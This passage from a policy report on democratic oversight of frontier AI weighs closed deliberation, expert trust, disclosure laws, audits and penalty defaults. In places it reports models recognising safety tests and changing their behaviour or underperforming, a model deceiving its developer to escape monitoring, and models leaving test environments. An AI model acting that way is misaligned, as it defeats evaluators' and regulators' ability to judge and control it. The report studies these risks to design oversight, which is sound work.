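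A closed session may produce more careful reasoning, but on behalf of fewer people. Meeting in private weakens the democratic side of deliberation because participants can settle on reasons that suit only themselves. A large audience can weaken the Socratic side, as speakers start to flatter the public, avoid admitting mistakes and make shallower arguments.

Jon Elster's comparison of two constitutional assemblies illustrates Chambers's argument. He found more serious argument in the closed convention at Philadelphia in 1787 than in the open assembly in Paris in 1789, where speakers played to the crowd. He also thought that secrecy made bargaining easier. The two assemblies differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove Chambers's argument.

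Suppose nine legislators hear the laboratory's staff in private. A member who had dismissed the danger can say that the result surprised her, and another can ask an elementary question about statistics without looking foolish on television. But if the only witnesses come from the laboratory and the developer, the committee may settle on a scheme that suits both and causes most of the delay for university researchers. Admitting a virologist with security clearance would make that less likely.

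Afterwards the committee owes everyone else an explanation. If it says only "We have seen the evidence and are satisfied," outsiders have nothing to weigh. It could instead report that the two groups of students had similar examination marks, and that three of its nine members thought the exercise too easy. It could also set a date for releasing the rest of the evidence. A rule about AI would need a much shorter delay than that for James Madison's notes on the 1787 Philadelphia convention, which appeared in 1840.

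### Trusting someone who has looked

Most citizens won't read a committee's explanation of the evidence. A shopkeeper with one evening a month for politics has to decide whether to trust the people who saw that evidence. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to asking citizens for blind deference, meaning obedience to decisions they can't control. She objects on these grounds to both rule by experts and proposals to let randomly chosen citizens decide for everyone else.

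Lafont's argument is about self-government, so the laboratory can't answer it just by being right. The shopkeeper would still be obeying a rule he couldn't examine and had no reason of his own to endorse. Estlund similarly describes an expert/boss fallacy, the mistake of thinking that knowing more gives someone a right to rule.

Lafont doesn't object to all deference, so the fact that everybody defers to engineers about bridges and to regulators about medicines doesn't count against her view. These examples suggest what makes some deference less blind. Doctors, patients, rival companies and courts can all notice a drug regulator's mistakes and act on them. The virus laboratory has no comparable critics if nobody else can see its work. A second institution with its own access to the model could repeat the exercise, and the law could require both to publish their disagreements.

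The philosopher Joseph Raz asks less of citizens. On his account, which Rost discusses, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They needn't understand its reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record. That is difficult when the authority warns of rare disasters. If ten years pass without an outbreak, the permits may have worked or the danger may never have existed. The laboratory could build a record on questions that are settled sooner, for example by publishing forecasts of how well the next ten models will do on harmless laboratory tasks and letting outsiders check the results.

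A trusted body also needs access that developers can't withdraw. As of early 2026, according to Rost, Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't compel a developer to share a model, and nobody had to tell Parliament when a developer refused. When the institute said nothing about a model, citizens couldn't tell whether its staff had found no problem or had never seen the model.

These arrangements weaken Lafont's objection considerably. The shopkeeper would still depend on other people, but some of them would have the means and the motive to catch the laboratory's mistakes.

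### When seeing the evidence isn't enough

Closed sessions and trusted bodies help only if the people who see the evidence can learn from it. Rost doubts they always can. He compares six arrangements that either oversee AI or have been proposed as models for overseeing it, and distinguishes six kinds of opacity.

| Kind of opacity | What prevents outsiders from judging | Rost's example | Would disclosure be enough? |
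|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner withholds information that others could understand | COMPAS | Yes |
| Complexity | There is more material than the overseer can review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised in the United States | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn ideas such as fairness into technical specifications | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Inspectors can't count abilities as they count centrifuges | Plans to copy nuclear inspection | No |
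| Adversarial | The model recognises a test and changes its behaviour | Testing by Britain's institute | No |
| Self-referential | The developer sets the standard, runs the test and interprets the result | Developers' voluntary commitments | No |

Rost draws his main boundary between the first four kinds and the rest because, he argues, better institutions can improve what overseers see in those four. This fits poorly with his claim that no institutional reform can remove epistemic opacity.

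Adversarial opacity matters most for the virus test. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, and he says that they adjust their answers when they do. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so the 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often models conceal what they can do. But if a model did hold back, its low score would mislead a closed committee as easily as the public, and publishing the full record might not expose the problem.

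A high score is stronger evidence than a low one because, as Rost notes, evaluations can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. If 12 students finished the exercise with the model's help, and the groups were otherwise alike, the model can help with that exercise. So a committee that trusts the laboratory can put more weight on a secret result that supports a strict rule than on one that supports a lenient rule.

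Rost supports his classification of six kinds of opacity with cases and other people's research. He also rated each arrangement on six criteria, including legitimacy and accountability, and counted how many were "strained" or "failing". American regulation of medical devices had one such criterion, and the voluntary commitments had six. These rough ratings are one analyst's judgments. The device regulator also has far stronger legal powers than anyone overseeing the voluntary commitments, so the ratings can't separate the effect of capable AI from the effect of weak institutions. Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test.

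### Reasons in a familiar form

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks when people will regard power over them as rightful. Afnan, in *Globalisation, Legitimacy and Public Deliberation*, distinguishes this descriptive sense of legitimacy from the normative question of whether the power is rightful. Abiri thinks people are more likely to accept rules when the reasons come in forms their country already trusts, such as court judgments, white papers and expert testimony at hearings. He takes this idea from Sheila Jasanoff, who calls a society's habits of testing claims in public its civic epistemology.

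Abiri recommends a short summary in plain language, with more detailed material behind it for specialists. He wants the documents to keep the same format and vocabulary so that readers can learn to navigate them. He also proposes that people affected by a serious decision get a letter explaining the reasons and a chance to have someone impartial reconsider it. These proposals help more with the shortage of attention than with the other two shortages, since nobody can check even a clear summary if the test it describes is secret.

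Abiri presents no new data but draws on earlier research, including Tom Tyler's work showing that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when the authorities explain them clearly. He writes mainly about AI systems that exercise power themselves, such as search engines and content moderation, so applying his proposals to laws about developers extends his argument.

Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that proper legal form made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, and even when the policy was online censorship. Abiri takes this as a sign that legal form can help, and warns against using it just for show. But the finding also means that a government could win acceptance for the permit scheme by giving it proper legal form, whether or not the test was any good.

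If the permit office rejected the virologist's application, it could send her a letter explaining why and let her appeal to a tribunal. She would recognise this procedure and might find it reassuring, but she would have better reason to be reassured if the tribunal's members were allowed to read the laboratory's file.

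## Which rules make developers disclose what they know?

A tribunal can read an AI developer's records only if a law gives it access. Several governments have passed such laws. In *United States*, a survey of the new duties, the lawyer Tam reports that California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that refuse. The United States Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

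### Periodic reports

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and, about every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

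The public can therefore read about models on sale, but only the state receives the summary of what happens inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that even the state doesn't see much, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of risk but not the test data behind them. Both laws also use the undefined term "extensively" to determine which internal uses count, and neither specifies which changes to a system require a new report. A company can retrain an internal model every week, and if it makes a large change the day after sending a summary, officials may not hear about it for three months.

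Developers write their own frameworks, so a company can make violations harder to prove by promising "appropriate testing" instead of ten specific tests. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to its heavier duties.

To protect trade secrets or security, a developer may cut passages from what it publishes. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Requiring an explanation comes close to what Gutmann and Thompson ask of officials who keep secrets, since readers at least learn that something is missing and can argue about the reason.

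Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require executives to sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An executive who could go to prison for a false signature has a good reason to ask staff what they have found. The proposal is a framework and not yet a bill.

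### Incident notices

A periodic report describes what a company expects to go wrong, while an incident notice describes something that has already happened, so it usually contains facts a regulator can check, such as a date or the name of a server. How much developers disclose in these notices depends on how the rules define an incident.

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. But the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, drops that condition. It covers any unauthorised access to the weights and any loss of control, according to *The FRONTIER Act* from the Office of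 Rep. Lori Trahan. Like SB 53, it also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm.

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act's wording might have required it, although OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that a model that strays from its task is not out of control.

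A shorter reporting deadline has a limited effect. The FRONTIER Act and the RAISE Act both allow 72 hours. If that limit had applied from 12 August, when OpenAI had an internal record of the breach, the notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the company sent its e-mail. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due two weeks before the e-mail. But both limits run from when the company discovers the incident, so neither would have shortened the eight weeks in which the records went unread. The notice would also have gone to an American official, and Australia would have depended on somebody forwarding it.

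Short deadlines make notices less accurate. OpenAI changed its account of whether the model had taken credentials, and it would presumably have known less after three days. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, addresses this by having them file an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm, and fuller reports later. If a legislature punishes companies for honest mistakes in a first notice, they will file notices that contain no useful information.

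Little of this information reaches the public quickly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature and, from 2027, must produce a yearly anonymised summary. Legislators can learn from this summary that incidents are becoming more common, but not whose models are involved.

### Audits

An auditor reads records that a company would not publish and gives an opinion on them. Illinois's SB 315 combines the transparency duties of California and New York with outside audits of whether developers follow their own safety policies, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. An audit shows whether a developer followed its policy, which nobody can learn from the policy itself. It doesn't show whether the policy was adequate, so a developer with a lax one could pass easily.

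The federal government has so far relied on voluntary audits. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In October, Hashim and Irwin's *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) reported that the White House had since launched a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A developer can meet that deadline by signing a contract, but legislators have far more reason to care about what the auditor may read and who receives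 the findings.

It is also unclear what the auditors would do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and finds that the proposed audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist. An AI auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised. But there is no agreed standard for deciding whether passing them makes a model safe, as there is for checking a company's books.

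Disclosure may also depend on who pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues describe an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

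The FRONTIER Act uses part of this approach. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report each year on whether they remained independent of the developers. These checks are sensible, but the Gujarat result suggests that having someone other than the companies choose and pay the auditors would help more.

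Outside testers would still be in short supply. Representative Josh Gottheimer told a Washington audience in November that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. He had a reason to stress this, because he was promoting a bill that would give such reviews to a government agency. But few organisations have ever examined a frontier model from the inside.

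### Information requests and subpoenas

Reports and notices contain what the law listed in advance, while an information request lets an official follow up. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require a developer of general-purpose models to hand over documents. If the documents aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public usually sees only the outcome of a request, such as a fine.

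Officials can only ask about things they suspect. The AI Act helps by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ computing operations, or once they know that it will. But the detailed reports required by the Code of Practice are due when a developer puts a model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that the main document for internal systems is the developer's general safety framework, which gives officials few leads.

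SB 53 contains no comparable power, and people disagree about how much that matters. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in the law. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe it more favorably as trusting companies to disclose evidence while empowering government bodies to check it, but they say California needs stronger institutions for evaluating models. Kwon and Casper's reading seems closer to the law's actual provisions, because the state receives summaries and can't demand the information behind them, so it mostly has to trust the companies.

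Legislatures can request information by subpoena. A committee can issue one without a new law, and its chair can usually publish the records it obtains. The subpoena is the only one of these instruments that delivers records directly to legislators, but its use depends on which party holds the majority. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and that their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies.

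A company can resist a subpoena by claiming legal privilege, reading the request narrowly or handing over far too much. It can also refuse outright, as the classified advertising website Backpage did when a US Senate subcommittee investigating child sex trafficking subpoenaed its records in October 2015. The Senate had to go to court, and the subcommittee didn't publish its report until January 2017. The internal documents showed that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime, and the company closed its adult section in the United States as the report came out. Disclosure changed the company's behaviour, but it took 15 months, and an AI developer may replace the model in question several times in that period. Subpoenas also tend to be unenforceable abroad, which limits what a committee in Canberra can do about a chief executive in San Francisco.

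### Protected channels for employees

Employees can tell officials about documents that officials wouldn't otherwise know to request. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who reported a concern monthly updates on the company's response. The law also protects employees who take a concern to a manager with power to investigate it, the Attorney General or a federal authority. The public gets an anonymised yearly summary.

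The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an accountant who notices that the testing budget has disappeared, or a contractor who reads the logs. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in the RAISE Act. Connecticut has passed a narrower law, which Tam describes as focusing on internal reporting and whistleblower protection.

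An employer can also dismiss someone and give another reason. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI fired three employees in October, one of whom said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Outsiders can't judge that claim without the company's records. SB 53 makes such claims easier to test in court. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, which gives it a reason to produce its personnel files.

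### Penalty default rules

Legislators can apply the same idea to the whole relationship between a developer and the state. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described it for contract law in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). Courts need default rules for questions that a contract leaves open, and the usual advice was to choose the rule most people would have agreed on. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a "penalty default", a rule that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal information to escape it.

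Their best-known example is an 1854 English case, *Hadley v Baxendale*. The owners of a mill sent a broken crankshaft away by carrier, the carrier was late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because he hadn't known that the mill would stop. The ruling gives a miller with a lot to lose a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then charge more and take more care. Eric Posner later argued that contract law contains no true penalty defaults, but the idea has proved useful outside contract law even if he is right.

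Bradley Karkkainen's *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006) examines how environmental law can make companies disclose what they know. If an agency must prove harm before it can restrict a factory, it needs facts that the company that owns the factory has a reason to withhold. If the law instead starts with a harsh restriction and eases it when the company provides evidence, the company has a reason to do the research. The Endangered Species Act works roughly like this. It forbids landowners to harm a protected animal, but they can get a permit by submitting a plan that shows what lives on the land and how they will conserve it.

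The default rule can greatly change how many developers disclose, as the scale of leniency used earlier shows. Suppose the facts about developers' models justify rules spread evenly between 0, the strictest, and 1, no rule at all, and every developer wants as much leniency as it can get. A developer that produces verifiable evidence gets the rule its facts justify, and any other gets the legal default, d. Developers will then produce evidence only if their facts justify a rule above d, which is one in ten of them if d is 0.9 and nine in ten if d is 0.1.

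The default also affects whether developers look for the facts. A developer that hasn't tested its model stays at d. One that tests gets its result or the default, whichever is more lenient, and on average this comes to (1 + d²) ÷ 2. The gain from testing is therefore

(1 + d²) ÷ 2 − d = (1 − d)² ÷ 2

A developer's gain from testing rises from 0.005 under a lenient default of 0.9, probably too little to justify much work, to 0.405 under a strict default of 0.1. A duty to publish whatever results exist can remove the reason to test, but a strict default makes testing worthwhile. Under a strict default, silence also counts as bad news automatically, so the rule doesn't depend on busy legislators being suspicious.

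The main weakness of penalty defaults is that producing evidence costs money. If it costs the equivalent of 0.2 on the scale, a developer facing a default of 0.1 will produce it only if its facts justify more than 0.3. For a small company the cost might be 0.5, and it would then accept the strict rule even if its facts justified 0.6. A legislature can exempt small companies or pay for their tests, but it can't simply soften the default, because large companies would then stop producing evidence too.

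A default that is too mild also fails, because businesses accept it rather than produce the evidence that would exempt them. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed chemicals unless they can show that the risk is insignificant. Printing a warning is usually cheaper than proving that none is needed, so Californians see the warnings almost everywhere and learn little from them.

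Some AI rules already put the burden of proof on developers. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that it doesn't. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would also shift the burden, since a developer that refused officials' requests could not release its model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring a licence before release shifts the burden furthest, because the developer cannot release the model by default.

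A rule's details can shift the burden back to the government. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government didn't finish on time, the developer could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk. This would protect companies from bureaucratic delay, but an understaffed agency would let models through without a full review, and developers would benefit from sending it more documents than it could read in time.

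A penalty default mainly gets developers to disclose favourable evidence. A licence applicant could submit only its best results, so the regulator has to choose the tests, run them itself or require a list of every test the company ran. The default also has to be credible, because a developer that expects Congress to repeal a strict rule within a year may spend its money on lobbying instead of testing. And if nobody outside a company can see what it does internally, a ban on unlicensed internal use will penalise only the companies that obey it.

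### The federal proposals compared

In early December 2026 Congress had three main frontier AI bills or drafts to consider. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the oldest, the FRONTIER Act, in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That version would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, LessWrong). In November Trahan released a revision that would set a federal minimum instead, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined it.

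Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Senator Mark Warner had proposed a different SAFE AI Act in July (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed on 3 December.

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They differ most in who examines the evidence. According to Hashim and colleagues, the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. An embedded evaluator could notice a model missing from every report, so the SAFE AI Act goes furthest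 towards solving the problem of internal deployment. Its drawback is that most of its provisions would start only after 18 months.

The table compares the main duties. It uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act for incidents and registration.

| Law or proposal | Who receives the information | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Office of Emergency Services | New model; internal risk assessment; critical incident | With release; about every three months; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Frameworks, model reports and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
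| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | State office within the Department of Financial Services | Largely as in California, plus registration | 72 hours for incidents | Frameworks and model reports |
| SB 315, Illinois (audits from 2028) | State authorities and an outside auditor | As in California and New York, plus a regular audit | Yearly for audits | Frameworks and model reports |
| AI Act, European Union (in force) | European Commission's AI Office | Model passes 10²⁵ operations; serious incident; written request | Two weeks; without undue delay; date set in the request | List of models with systemic risk; a summary of training data |
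| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Registration; new model; critical incident | 72 hours for incidents | Registry of large developers; model reports |
| MONITOR Act (pending) | Commerce regulator and verification organisations | Planned release | Approval before release | A lawful release shows that the regulator approved the model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Planned internal or external deployment | Testing before deployment | A lawful release shows that the Commerce Secretary did not block the model |

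Licensing laws, the strictest proposals, could leave the public with the least information. The government may learn a great deal about a model while voters learn only that it was approved. A licensing bill therefore needs a separate duty to publish the reasons for approval, such as which tests the regulator relied on and how the model scored.

All of this may change soon. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that a bipartisan group of senators has also proposed a narrower transparency law, which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce.

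### Do disclosure duties change decisions?

There is hardly any evidence from AI yet. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and California has not published its first yearly summary of incidents. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as something the company did on its own, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

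Older fields such as drinking water regulation offer better evidence. In the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to start sending customers reports on contaminants, and the larger suppliers had to mail them to every household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) estimated that, in Massachusetts, the mailing requirement cut violations at the larger suppliers by 30 to 44 per cent. Customers could act on these reports because each contaminant had a legal limit and a standard test. Readers of a report on an AI model have no such limits to compare it with, so the same requirement would probably achieve less.

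AI developers could register their safety tests before running them, as researchers do with clinical trials. A committee that hears about three results could then check whether they came from three tests or 20. From about 2000, researchers running large heart trials funded by the American government began to register in advance what they would measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found that 17 of 30 earlier trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 later ones. Other things changed over those years, but the most likely explanation is that researchers could no longer pick the most flattering measure after seeing the results.

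Some apparent successes of disclosure rules have disappeared on reanalysis. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) credited the grades with a fall of about 20 per cent in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data and found that a salmonella outbreak had inflated the figures from before the grades were introduced, and the effect disappeared. Anyone evaluating a disclosure law passed after the incidents of 2026 could make the same mistake, because incidents may fall after an unusually bad year even if the law has no effect.

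### What disclosure costs

Developers object that disclosure helps attackers and rivals, and that it makes people write reports instead of improving safety. These objections are stronger against some disclosure rules than others.

Security is a good reason not to publish the exact method a model used to break into a server. It is a weaker reason to withhold the method from a regulator, but it still carries some weight, because intruders got into government systems in both Australia and Canada in 2026. A central archive of unpatched weaknesses would be an attractive target. Reading sensitive files on the company's premises creates less risk than taking copies away, which is another advantage of embedded evaluators.

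Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies tend to claim. Rivals could learn something from a model's architecture or training data, but not much from the number of times it left its test environment. A legislature can let a company keep its architecture and training data secret and still require it to report that number. SB 53 lets the developer decide first what to redact, and a regulator without access to the full text can't easily dispute that decision.

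The complaint about paperwork deserves more attention than safety advocates usually give it. When California was considering SB 53, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called the bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and "untethered to measurable standards", according to Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*. His complaint about standards has some merit and resembles the Institute for Security and Technology's point about audits. But it is a reason to develop standards, which will be difficult if nobody outside the companies sees any results.

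OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's audit requirement, which Transformer takes as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous. Amodei has since proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, as well as outside evaluators with "employee-like access". So the burden of compliance is not a persuasive objection from the largest developers, at least to rules of this kind. But their support doesn't prove that the Illinois law will reveal much, since a company might also endorse an audit because it expects the audit to find nothing.

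Heavy penalties for failing to report can make reports less useful. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) examines American banks, which must report transactions that look like money laundering. If the fine for missing one is high enough, a bank reports almost everything, and investigators can no longer tell which reports it takes seriously. AI developers could do the same with incidents. If a company sent California 2,000 notices a year and only ten mattered, the Office of Emergency Services might take a long time to find those ten. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident reports among the decisions California has to make early. The state could start by asking developers to rank their notices by seriousness and penalising those that bury a serious incident among trivial ones.

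## How have governments made frontier AI rules so far?

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require less of developers than earlier drafts did. Drafters may drop a requirement because someone showed it wouldn't work or because a powerful company disliked it, and readers can't tell which from the final wording. To tell, they need to know who set the agenda, whom the drafters listened to, where the facts came from, how much of this the public could see, and what changed as a result.

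### The Senate's closed forums

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, began holding nine private meetings called the AI Insight Forums. About 150 guests attended over three months. The first meeting had 22, including the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, along with union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers critical of the industry. Senators could listen but had to submit questions in writing, and Elizabeth Warren was among those who complained about this.

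Schumer told reporters that he had asked the guests whether government should help regulate AI, and that they all raised a hand. Raising a hand committed them to nothing, and a company that wanted light rules could do so as sincerely as one that wanted strict rules.

The senators gave up the benefits of a public hearing without gaining the freer questioning that a closed session can allow. Many guests' written statements did become public, so outsiders could at least read what those guests chose to say.

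In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues from both parties published a roadmap. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI and left regulation mostly to the ordinary committees. No binding federal rule for frontier developers followed.

### California's veto and second attempt

Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue developers over catastrophes. A safety group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill, so in this case critics of the industry set the agenda.

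The argument over the bill was unusually public. In July Anthropic published a letter offering to support the bill if Wiener changed the text. The company objected to a proposed state agency and to letting the Attorney General sue over poor safety practices before they had caused any harm. In August the legislature dropped the agency and narrowed the power to sue. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed the bill, in a letter from Jason Kwon, the executive who appeared before the Australian committee two years later. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it.

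Legislators heard developers disagree with one another and employees disagree with their employers. They got little information they could verify. Opponents predicted that companies would leave California, and supporters predicted severe risks from the next models, but neither side produced internal records that a committee could check.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and published his reasons. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. These reasons are hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which also applies only to very large models. He may have minded the narrow scope less because the new law's duties were lighter, but in that case he probably vetoed the first bill because of its heavier duties.

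After vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier AI. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly criticised the bill, and her start-up had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against it. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took comments for three weeks and released the final version in June. The report recommended more transparency, outside assessment of models, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It cited tobacco and oil companies, whose own research had revealed harms long before the public learned of them.

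Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July he added duties based on the report. In September the legislature removed a requirement for outside audits from 2030, even though the working group had recommended outside assessment. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's code. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

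The report seems to have changed the politics more than it changed what legislators knew. SB 1047 already included incident reporting, whistleblower protection and audits, so the working group largely recommended measures that Newsom had rejected as part of a larger package. SB 53 can fairly be called a compromise, since it kept the first two and left out the audits, the shutdown duty and the liability for catastrophes. The working group relied mainly on published research and historical cases, and legislators still had little information from inside the companies when they voted.

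### The EU's thousand participants

The EU's AI Act left much of the detail of its rules for general-purpose models to the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission appointed 13 experts to write the code, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback (Euronews, 2025). The experts published three drafts. They finished on 10 July 2025, about two months late (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission says participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks, and model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

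*Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence. The report says the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, but only a little over 30 of them, including 15 American companies, received invitations to the provider workshops. The other 350 or so could not attend, and sources told the campaigners that the minutes promised to these organisations never arrived.

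In the general meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted for their favorites, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up later to find allies.

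Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" the model developers. Other participants did heavily outnumber the developers, but they did not have the same advantage in access to the people writing the text. Access matters more than numbers if the standard is an equal opportunity for influence.

The Commission had a good reason to hold separate workshops, because drafters have to ask the companies that would run a test whether it is feasible. But the economic models described earlier support hearing from a critic in public after the company, and the workshops included some 30 firms with broadly similar interests and no critic. Publishing the minutes would have been an easy remedy, because rights groups could then have seen the companies' claims and corrected any errors.

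Some changes in the text match what companies asked for. Google and Microsoft both argued, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the list of risks every signatory must assess to an optional list, and the third draft moved it. Because the two companies shared wording, their papers were not independent, and the drafters should have counted them as one opinion. The third draft also softened a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets into a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about it.

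None of this proves that lobbying caused the changes. The drafters could have decided independently that discrimination belonged under the AI Act's rules for particular uses, such as hiring. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) credits the survey, the provider workshops and the working groups together with "substantial changes", so readers can't tell whose comment led to which change. A table listing each major change and the argument for it would have let outsiders judge.

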